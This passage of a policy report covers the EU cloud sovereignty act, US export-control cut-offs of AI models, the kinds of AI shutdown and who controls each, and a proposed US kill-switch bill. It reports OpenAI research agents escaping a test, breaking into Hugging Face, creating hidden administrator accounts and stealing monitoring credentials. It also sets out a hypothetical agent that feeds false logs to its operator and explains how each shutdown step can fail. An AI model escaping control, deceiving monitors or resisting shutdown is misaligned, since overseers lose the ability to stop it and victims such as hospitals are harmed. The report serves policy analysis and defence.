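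The act would work largely through what public bodies buy. Each member state would assess how much protection each kind of public work needs, and public bodies would then choose cloud services with a matching "Union assurance level". According to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, this scales up ideas member states have already tried, notably France's SecNumCloud certificate. The second column below follows the summary in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, and the third applies the June test.

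| Level | What the service must have | What a US order could still stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure located in the EU | Any American-run service, and any American model on it |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from countries outside the EU | American models; perhaps the service, if an American company still has a part in it |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | American models, if the provider offers any |
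| 4 | Full transparency and control over the supply chain, with no foreign interference | Little at first; later, supplies of new American chips |

Rules about location, ownership and staff apply to whoever runs the machines, but the June order applied to the company that made the model. A French-owned cloud with French engineers would therefore have lost Fable 5 the same evening as everyone else. Chavez similarly writes that a European-owned service may still need American chips, software, models, updates or support. He has held senior policy jobs at Google and Microsoft, which would gain from the alternative he prefers, but the June order supports his point about models.

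Other critics think the act is too weak. Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) find in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the Open Future foundation, that level 2 leaves room for arrangements with the big American cloud companies. Level 3 has an exception for "associated third countries", which the Commission could grant after the act becomes law. About 70% of public-sector activities would fall under level 1, which offers no protection against an order like June's.

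That may be reasonable for much of the 70%. A town council could manage without its drafting tool for eighteen days, but an ambulance service might not cope without a model that sorts its calls. Whether the act protects against a cut-off therefore depends heavily on how carefully member states classify the work. Irion also criticises the proposal for leaving hardware out of the assessment. That omission matters less in a sudden cut-off order, because chips already in a data centre keep working, but it would matter a great deal in a dispute lasting years.

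The proposal also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. If European operators own the new machines, the extra capacity could do more than the ownership rules to help Europe run models that nobody can withdraw.

### Local staff and a copy in Switzerland

American cloud companies already sell Europeans some protection. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from its global network, and only EU residents operate it. Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues judge its legal protection narrower than that of locally owned clouds. Two French examples they give are S3NS, which uses Google's technology and belongs mostly to the defence company Thales, and Bleu, a joint venture of French companies that uses Microsoft's technology.

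In June, customers of all three clouds would have lost Fable 5 but kept their files, other software and most of their models, because the order named two models and no cloud. If an order had been aimed at the clouds, Amazon's would have been the most exposed. A French operator might have continued for some time without Google's or Microsoft's help, until it needed a repair or security update that only those companies could supply.

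Microsoft has also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European operations, but a ruling might come too late. Anthropic's first ruling against the Pentagon came 23 days after the formal designation, longer than the June controls lasted. As Chavez explains, promises like Microsoft's can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give a customer grounds to challenge it, but a sanctions order overrides any contract.

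Microsoft's most unusual commitment is to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if the company has to stop serving them. The partners would also need machines, the customers' data and engineers able to run a very large system they hadn't built. If they had prepared for this, they might restore email and document storage. The copy would have been more useful to the International Criminal Court than to users of Fable 5, because a language model also needs its weights, and Anthropic owned Fable 5's. The US government might also threaten partners that used the American code, which would be serious for any firm with business in the United States.

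### Keeping a model at home

A closed model passes the June test if the customer already has a copy that the developer can't switch off, like the US military's copy of Claude. A foreign ministry with such a copy could have kept using it through June, because nobody in Washington could have turned off the ministry's machines. But the order could have stopped updates and technical help, and the ministry might have broken its licence by continuing to use the model.

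Getting a copy of the model's weights is difficult. Sending weights abroad is plainly an export, so the US government could easily restrict it. A developer may also refuse, because every extra site that holds the weights gives thieves another target.

A country that trains its own model doesn't need another country's permission to use it. The model would keep working after a cut-off as long as the finished weights run on domestic machines, but it is likely to be much weaker than the one it replaces. The United States Studies Centre advises Australia against trying, in *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI. Here's why*. *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), the University of Surrey's summary of the paper by Woodward and Rogoyski, calls competing head-to-head with the United States and China "all but impossible". A national model can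 be good enough for translating confidential documents, as Ticino's is. It would be a poor replacement for Mythos at a cyber defence agency, which wanted Mythos because other models couldn't do the same work.

Open weights on a country's own chips pass the test too, and with a stronger model than most countries could train. The Surrey researchers see a political weakness in this fallback. If the United States restricted its own use of Chinese open models and asked its allies to do the same, one government would control both the allies' main supply and their fallback. But Washington couldn't delete an ally's copy, so an ally that had already downloaded the model could refuse, though refusing might hurt it.

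Whether a fallback is worth its price depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much harm the fallback would prevent. It pays for itself if the harm from one cut-off exceeds

yearly cost of the fallback ÷ (yearly chance of a cut-off × share of the harm it prevents)

Suppose that the fallback costs $100 million spread over five years, which is within Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, that the chance of a cut-off is 10% a year, and that a slightly weaker model would prevent 70% of the harm. The fallback is then worth buying if a cut-off would cost the country more than

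20 ÷ (0.1 × 0.7) ≈ $286 million

The 10% and the 70% are guesses. An eighteen-day outage could easily cost a country that much if its hospitals, banks and power companies all used the same foreign model, but probably wouldn't if civil servants mainly used the model to summarise documents.

The University of Surrey group makes five recommendations to the British government:

1. Run frontier AI locally as protection against a foreign kill switch, instead of trying to build it in Britain.
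2. Put the risk of losing access on national risk registers and into procurement terms.
3. Negotiate guarantees of access between governments, not through commercial contracts.
4. Invest realistically in what a mid-sized country can afford, especially in training skilled people.
5. Keep spending on basic cyber security.

Only the first recommendation would on its own have kept a model running in June. The second would have shown ministers which services were about to fail. The fifth would have reduced the damage, since the attacks documented by August, when the group wrote, had exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. A defender can fix all of these without a leading model. But such fixes will protect less as models get better at finding new flaws, which is a reason to follow the first recommendation as well.

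### What a guarantee would say

The third recommendation covers the newest models, which local copies can't provide because most are available only from their developers' servers. A country that wants these models has to accept some dependence. A company can't promise to keep serving its customers against its own government's orders, so any such promise has to come from the government. Stanford FSI describes one possible bargain of this kind, "assured access" to frontier AI in exchange for commitments on safety and security.

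Chavez proposes rules that would protect only allies and trusted partners that keep their own security commitments, and only systems whose failure would affect the public, such as health care and critical infrastructure.

Washington could cut off such a partner only for evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach, theft of weights, or something similarly damaging. It would normally have to give notice, name the law it was using and allow the partner time to fix the problem, though it could use a faster procedure in narrowly defined emergencies. It would have to try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover. Even after a full cut-off, AI that essential public services rely on would keep running. If the government was concerned about a whole model rather than a particular customer,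 it would have to choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with the problem.

To get data from a foreign government or operator of essential services, US authorities would normally ask it directly, with notice and a chance to object, before going to its cloud provider. Foreign intelligence collection can't work this way, so Chavez wants Congress to write the existing limits on such collection into law.

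Under these rules, officials would have had to explain why the June order needed to exclude every foreigner, and a hospital in an allied country should have kept its access. They might not have had to give advance notice, because they would probably have called a way past Fable 5's safeguards an emergency.

The rules would have worked only if someone had prepared for them. On the evening of the order, Anthropic could not check nationality, and it could not have picked out allied hospitals either. A guarantee therefore needs a list of protected customers, with separate accounts, drawn up before any dispute. The list used to restore Mythos 5 on 26 June was of this kind, but the organisations reported to be on it were American companies and agencies.

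After the order, leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, reportedly discussed a similar idea, a channel for trusted partners that would restore access for vetted allies and firms. EU officials later asked for one. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, met Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit in Evian, as RUSI notes, but Anthropic could not have restored French access without a licence from the US government.

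A government's promise would not protect against every way of losing access to a model. SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without any US order, and the University of Surrey group warns that some AI developers depend on huge continuing investment. Chavez therefore wants each agreement to bind the company too, both to continuity plans and to ensuring that the customer can move elsewhere.

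### Promises that the next president can withdraw

A president who makes such a promise can't stop a successor from breaking it. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Chavez describes the underlying problem as permanent power with temporary restraint, because the sanctions and export-control laws stay in force until Congress repeals them, while a policy of using them sparingly can end overnight.

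In 2000, the United States ended Selective Availability, its practice of deliberately degrading the GPS signal for civilians. A later president could have restarted it. In 2007, the government committed to building its future satellites without that capability, which a new president can't add to satellites already in orbit. In Hohfeld's terms, the government first chose not to use a power, then planned to give it up.

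A similar step for AI would be to give an ally a working copy of the weights. With a hosted model, a guarantee of access can only be a promise, because whoever runs the servers can always turn them off. The value of that promise depends on how much the United States would lose by breaking it.

Chavez wants Congress eventually to put the limits into a statute, which is much harder to undo than an executive order. A statute would help, but the June order depended on a doubtful reading of a statute, and nobody stopped it in time. A law limiting cut-offs would therefore need to give affected customers a hearing within days.

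If the United States broke a public promise of access without a good reason, other buyers would also trust American suppliers less. The Trump administration has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms, and officials called this promise "ironclad" after a meeting in spring 2026. This promise covers chips, which a country can keep using once it has them, even if the promise is later broken. A promise of access to a hosted model would have to be kept for as long as the country relied on the model.

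A dependent country may also be able to withhold something the United States wants, such as minerals, cheap energy, valuable data or access to a large market. Participants in the workshop summarised by Stanford FSI thought that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust, such mutual leverage matters more than assurances. They also warned that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because suppliers will then find alternatives. Small countries with little to withhold would have the weakest guarantees.

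A guarantee is still worth having if it makes a cut-off less likely. In the earlier example, if a guarantee lowered the yearly chance of a cut-off from 10% to 5%, the fallback would pay for itself only if a cut-off would cost more than about $570 million. Some countries could then reasonably do without a fallback for less important work. But services that people's lives depend on should have one anyway, because the country can't check its estimate of the chance of a cut-off and might learn too late that the estimate was wrong.

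### Why a supplier would want to keep the power

The supplying country has good reasons not to promise uninterrupted access or long notice before a cut-off. A customer in a friendly country may resell access to a hostile one, protect its accounts badly or use the model for an attack. According to press reports cited by the Social Cyber Institute, one of the concerns behind the June order was that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a South Korean telecommunications company with links to China, without the administration's prior approval. If Washington had promised never to interrupt access for South Korean firms, it would have had to break that promise or leave a possible leak open. Weeks of notice could also defeat the purpose of a cut-off, because an attacker may need only hours and nobody can get stolen weights back.

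The power to withdraw a model can also lead a supplier to accept more customers, including many it would probably refuse if it couldn't stop misuse after it began. An ally that wants early access to the most capable models therefore has its own reason to accept that the supplier keeps some power to cut off that access.

These are good arguments for acting quickly against a particular customer, but they don't justify an order against every foreigner. The reported flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was as useful to American criminals as to foreign ones, so nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous. The order also took the model away from people using it for defence, and cyber security leaders urged the government to lift it, according to the United States Studies Centre.

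Frequent cut-offs would also weaken the supplier's position by encouraging customers to find substitutes. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI in any case. The Surrey researchers point to satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington would deny the GPS signal led Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou. Europe had started Galileo before the American commitment of 2007 and continued it afterwards. A guarantee for AI would probably have more influence if it came before Europe had spent the money on alternatives.

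The supplier has most reason to withhold the files of its newest and most dangerous models. For those, an ally can realistically hope for hosted access with a guarantee. It has a better chance of getting local copies of older or less dangerous models, which could keep essential work going if the guarantee failed.

### Where the act and the guarantees stand

The EU act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to it, and Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) expected the four levels to be one of their main points of dispute. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Several European groups support the act, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. One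 of these is CCIA, the trade association that backed Anthropic in court, which published Peters's statement *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) on the day the proposal came out.

The two members leading the Parliament's work have proposed stricter audits, fewer loopholes and a duty on public authorities to justify choosing closed software over open source. Cattan (2026), who supports these changes, reports in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* that they also want more consistent obligations for public bodies and private companies. The Council has drafted its own two sets of amendments, which were not yet public in early December.

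The guarantees are less advanced than the act. When Chavez wrote in July, the G7 channel was reportedly still under discussion, and the assurance to the Emirates was neither a law nor a general pledge against cut-offs. He suggests testing binding terms in the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to selected sales of American AI. But most allies buy AI through ordinary commercial contracts, so they would gain nothing from the trial unless Washington later extended the terms to them.

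## What it takes to shut a running model down

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it stopped answering customers' requests but kept the weights, so it could bring the model back the day after the controls ended. Most people would call that a shutdown, but they might also use the word for closing one customer's account or destroying every copy of a model. A politician who asks for an AI "kill switch", a mechanism for stopping a system quickly, could mean any of five acts.

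### Five acts called "shutdown"

| Act | What stops | What may continue | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | One customer's use | The model, for everyone else | Yes, within minutes |
| Ending all inference | Every copy that the operator runs | Copies on other organisations' machines | Yes, by loading the weights again |
| Cutting a data centre's network or power | The building's contact with the outside, or everything in it | Copies in other buildings | Yes, though a sudden power cut can destroy unsaved work |
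| Sealing the weights | Any new use of the sealed files | Copies already loaded into chip memory; files elsewhere | Yes, by whoever holds the key |
| Deleting every copy | The model, for good | Imitations trained on its answers | No |

Sealing a model means encrypting its stored weights and restricting access to the key, so that nobody can load them. It doesn't affect a copy that is already running. Ending inference stops that copy but leaves the file usable, so anyone with access can start the model again, perhaps within minutes, judging by Hyperstack's test of Kimi K3. A company that wants a dangerous model to stay off has to seal the weights and end inference.

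Deletion is permanent only if it is complete, and a developer may not know how many copies it has. If the K2-Horizon team kept every save from the main training of its largest model, it would have about 1,800 versions. A commercial developer also has backups, adapted versions and copies at cloud partners. Nobody can delete published weights from other people's drives. If every copy is encrypted with the same key and nobody has kept a spare key, destroying the key has the same effect as destroying the files.

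Deletion also destroys evidence. Investigators who want to know why a model misbehaved usually need to run it, and sealing keeps that possible. Sealing is compatible with Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its released models. Deletion makes sense mainly when the risk that someone will steal or restart the model outweighs what people could learn from it.

### Who controls each switch

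Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when instruments detect a hazard. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares AI kill switches to these systems. It sorts the possible switches by level, from chips and buildings up to software and networks. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who are technically able to carry out a shutdown order and may be neither the model's developer nor its owner.

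Actions at each level can also be narrow or broad. On a network, someone can block a single address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, someone can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The table below applies this scheme to a hosted model running in a rented data centre.

| Level | Who controls it | Narrow and broad actions | What the broad action also disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
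| Accounts | Developer or cloud company that sells access | Close one account; refuse all requests | Every customer's work |
| Agent software | Deployer | Remove one tool; switch off the product | The deployer's other users |
| Model | Whoever runs the serving software | End one session; stop every copy | Every service built on the model |
| Network | Data centre operator; internet providers | Block one address; disconnect the building | Other tenants' services |
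| Machines | Data centre operator; the renter, by remote command | Disconnect one chip; switch off the building | Other tenants' services and stored files |
| Electricity | Utility or grid operator | Disconnect one building; disconnect a district | Homes, shops and hospitals nearby |

Narrow actions, such as closing a single account, cause less damage, but the operator has to know which account is responsible. An operator who knows only that a rogue agent is somewhere on 500 servers may have to switch off all of them. Good records therefore make a shutdown less disruptive.

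The right switch also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or restricting access to the interface could stop a person who is misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has left its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several people to coordinate broader actions at once. Strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Whoever orders a shutdown has to find out where the incident is coming from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to reach them. They also need a way to check that the action worked.

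### Six steps and how each can fail

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists possible responses to loss of control, where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, in order of escalation. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. The report leaves out misuse by people and ordinary breakdowns because in those cases the authorities can order an owner to act.

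1. **Monitoring**, by the developer or deployer. It fails if the system conceals what it is doing or nobody is watching carefully enough.
2. **Voluntary disconnection from the network and cancellation of passwords and other credentials**, by the developer or cloud provider. It fails if the agent has accounts that no human knows about.
3. **Shutting down the model**, by the developer. It fails if copies are already running on machines that the developer doesn't control.
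4. **Shutting down the facility**, by the data centre operator. It fails if the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal, but it takes time.
5. **Compelled disconnection from the network**, by internet providers and others who carry the building's traffic. It fails if the authorities miss a single route, and their legal powers for this are untested, poorly suited to it, or both.
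6. **Disconnection from the electricity grid**, by the utility, grid operator or government. It fails if backup power keeps the building running or the agent can use computers outside the United States.

One cause can defeat several of the six steps at once. If each of the first five failed one time in five, independently of the others, all five would fail together only about once in 3,000 cases. But false records can both hide an agent from its developer and convince the data centre operator that nothing is wrong. A capable system might also resist being stopped, for example by deceiving or threatening the people who could stop it. Colgan and colleagues therefore think that several simultaneous failures would not be due to chance alone.

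They acknowledge that the ladder is also useless against an agent that can move to other machines faster than people can find it and issue an order. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so an agent could run in many more places than a developer could have trained it, and those places are smaller and harder to see.

### Why cutting the power is slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if US authorities decided tomorrow to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. The people who wrote those rules did not anticipate a building whose computers could endanger people thousands of miles away. Utilities disconnect customers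 who don't pay, and sometimes whole districts when supplies run short, but those powers exist to protect the utility's income and the grid.

If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see a court order as the realistic route to a shutdown, and cutting grid power as a weak fallback at best. But by the time a court ordered a disconnection, the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

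Disconnecting a data centre from the grid, even lawfully and immediately, might not stop its machines. Data centres switch automatically to backup power, with batteries that take over at once and generators that can run for much longer. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running this way after losing their grid connection. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia, about 60 data centres that had together been drawing some 1,500 megawatts switched to their own supplies almost simultaneously.

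If the authorities cut the power to a building with 48 hours of generator fuel, an agent running on a one-terabyte model could still send out its weights about twenty times at one gigabit per second. It would therefore be better to cut the network before the power. To turn the building off completely, the authorities would also need someone inside to stop the generators, and that person could probably switch off the right machines instead.

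The legal finding matters less in an extreme emergency. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard legal obstacles, and the June order showed that a company may obey a legally doubtful letter the same evening. The law is more of an obstacle when a moderately dangerous system is running in a known building and the operator refuses to act or can't be reached. Few operators would want to protect a customer whose agent was attacking hospitals, so refusals would probably be rare. But an operator might doubt the accusation, and officials would then have no quick way to overrule it.

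### A licensed model in a rented building

Colgan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the intermediate case. A developer licenses a closed model for private deployment. A mid-sized firm trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent on computing capacity it leases in a colocation centre, a building that several companies share. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees.

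Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm false logs. The developer can't see the problem either, because the firm's requests never pass through the developer's machines. Cancelling credentials fails because the agent has created more under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list.

The developer's practical control ended when it delivered the weights. Its licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the altered agent or the machines. The agent would keep running even if the developer ended the licence, refused to supply updates and sued.

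The firm could still switch off its own servers if somebody convinced it that its logs were false. Otherwise, the data centre operator has the best chance of stopping the agent. It can disconnect one customer's machines without harming the other tenants, and its own meters for electricity and network traffic are harder for the agent to falsify than the firm's logs. However, the meters may show only that the customer is busy, so the operator would have to break a contract on somebody else's word or wait for a court order. Victims would probably notice the attack first, but a hospital, for example, may not know which data centre the attack is coming from or whom to call there.

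If the operator refused, the authorities would have to reach every company that carries the building's network traffic. Cutting the building's electricity would switch all the tenants to backup power, so the agent would keep running.

A developer could keep more control by using confidential computing and requiring the machines to get a key from the developer each time they load the model. Withholding the key would prevent the model from restarting. If the machines also had to renew the key every hour, withholding it would soon stop a running model too. But some customers choose private deployment precisely so that the supplier can't cut them off. A foreign ministry would have good reason to reject this design, since the US government could order the developer to withhold the key.

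### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI had to stop models that had escaped its control and broken into Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and said that the models were looking for answers to the test and that some of their usual safeguards were off. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents, each working in a separate environment, shared information on a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

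Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort real warnings from routine ones, flagged it after connecting several signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents' last action there was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was about 46 hours after they first ran a command of their own on Hugging Face's servers, going by the timeline in OpenAI's August technical report. Most of those hours fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

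Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems but couldn't stop the models behind it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data had been affected. Meanwhile, agents were still running at OpenAI and had turned to its internal network.

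OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. The next day, OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they had both been tracing the same stolen credentials.

OpenAI began stopping the runs about 255 hours after the intrusion started early on 9 July. All but six of those hours passed before the alert, so a better alarm could have saved more than ten days, compared with only a few hours for a faster shutdown.

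OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team had already seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the system that agents had been misusing, which also erased the message board, and the tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuilt system starting up. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) also reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

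After the alert, OpenAI staff first ended the active tests, and by 20 July they had blocked new ones. They removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Unknown accounts like these can defeat the ladder's second step. By 23 July, they reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model and others derived from it. Four days later, it shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been in light use. OpenAI took ten days from the alert to reach that last version, even though it was looking for copies of its own model.

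OpenAI then encrypted the research model's weights, moved them to restricted storage and removed the copies researchers had been using. The company could still study the model or run it again.

Stopping the agents didn't undo what they had done. On 19 July, a different internal OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to one of the company's systems. A shutdown therefore has to include a search for stolen credentials, new accounts and programs on other people's machines, because another agent can use them to continue what the earlier ones were doing.

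The incident tested only the first three steps of the ladder. OpenAI owned the weights, controlled the machines and wanted the models stopped, so nobody had to persuade an unwilling operator or disconnect a building. A licensed model that another firm had altered would probably take longer to stop.

### Automatic shutdown

Because agents work at all hours and much faster than people, OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. The company is putting more computing power into AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and setting severity levels that determine how staff must respond.

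False alarms limit how much a company can automate. A monitor that checks a million agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 would stop 100 harmless runs a day. This would inconvenience researchers but be easy to fix. But if each alarm shut down every model the company runs, its customers would have no service. Automation therefore suits narrow steps that the company can quickly reverse, such as pausing one agent or freezing its credentials. For broader steps, the monitor can alert a person with the authority to act, provided that someone is always on duty.

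### Switches built into chips

A switch inside the chip could stop a model even if the data centre operator refused to help. American proposals for controls in chips have mostly aimed at smuggling, not at runaway AI. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

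One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A response within 10 milliseconds is good evidence that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server, unless someone has extracted the chip's key. A smuggler can delay the response but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow response is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

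A location check provides information but can't turn a chip off. To do that, the controller could send the chip a command, which works only if the chip is connected and accepts it. Alternatively, the chip could be designed to stop unless it receives a new electronic permit every month. That would eventually stop even a chip that nobody could find, but a month is far too long to wait in an emergency like OpenAI's. A much shorter period would make every customer depend on the permit service, and an hour-long outage could halt hospitals and banks.

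Nvidia objects to any built-in kill switch. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a permanent switch that the owner doesn't control is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He distinguished it from features such as finding or wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could turn off. Days before Reber's statement, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied installing any.

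The objection is strong against a remote off switch, since anyone who stole one signing key might be able to stop many machines at once. It is weaker against a location check that can't turn anything off, though even that would reveal where customers keep their chips. In December 2025, Nvidia itself announced optional software that lets data centre owners monitor their chips, including their location. This suits honest owners, but smugglers would not install it.

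Neither house of Congress had passed the Chip Security Act by the end of 2025. In their November 2026 guide, Feldgoise and colleagues still described mandatory AI kill switches as a proposal by policymakers. One such proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their most advanced models, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The German broadcaster DW explains that companies would do this by disabling or slowing technical processes, not with a physical switch.

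## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and under what rules

Congress has never passed a law on ordering a company to shut down an AI model, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control law instead. Within days, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the US government has enormous power over the most capable models but no coherent legal framework for using it, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. Legislators in Washington and London have proposed dedicated shutdown powers, and California is considering requiring companies to build shutdown switches.

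### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July.

It applies to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has to comply if it operates such a system or a product that contains one, offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. The secretary would update these definitions every year.

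Hyperstack charged $2 an hour for each H100 chip, so $100 million would buy 50 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, that is enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, or seven times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At the same price, the main training stage of the largest K2-Horizon model would have cost only about $3 million. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match today's $100 million model for about $12.5 million in two years. The secretary would therefore have to lower the threshold repeatedly to keep covering models this capable.

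If regulators counted revenue separately for each model, the revenue condition would exempt every new model from the law until at least the following January. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025 because Anthropic launched it in June 2026. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from all of a company's large models, and the secretary could clarify this by rule.

The bill would require the companies it covers to be able to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. The secretary would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

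The secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and determining that one of these things had happened outside testing:

- Somebody or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator had not intended, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
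- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal its developer or operator had not intended, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting into its own weights without permission.

The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. CISA would then check that it had.

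A company that objected would have 48 hours to petition the secretary, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiration date for an order.

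Fines would reach $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations. For a company that only just met the revenue condition, 25 days at the higher rate would use up a year's revenue from its covered systems. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep the model running. The government would then have to ask a court to make the company stop.

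The bill was still a proposal in November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends.

### Three cases that test its reach

A developer that publishes its weights and hosts nothing would probably fall outside the bill, because a download is probably not a "hosted service" or a "similar mechanism", and the developer may earn very little from a model it gives away. Large companies that host the model could fall within the bill, and each could shut down its own copy. When updating the definitions, the secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available, so a later rule might cover the developer too. But no developer can stop inference on other people's machines, so a rule that required this would in effect ban developers from publishing weights.

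If a company uses its best model only in-house and sells no other large model, the bill doesn't apply to it, because it makes no large model available to anyone. This is a serious gap, because a company like the one in the SL5 draft may have little reason to sell access to its best model. A company such as OpenAI, which has both public and in-house models, would come under the bill because of its public ones. Its duty to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity" could then extend to its in-house models, though a court might disagree, since the sentence that sets out the duty doesn't mention them.

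Incidents that begin in testing are the most awkward case, because the attack on Hugging Face began that way. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to that attack, but the bill excludes anything within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Under the bill's definition, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) must take place in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's servers have plainly left one. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on Lieu's website, points out that a person who did the same would have committed a felony. The sensible reading is that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, but OpenAI could still have argued that everything they did was part of a structured test, a term the bill doesn't define.

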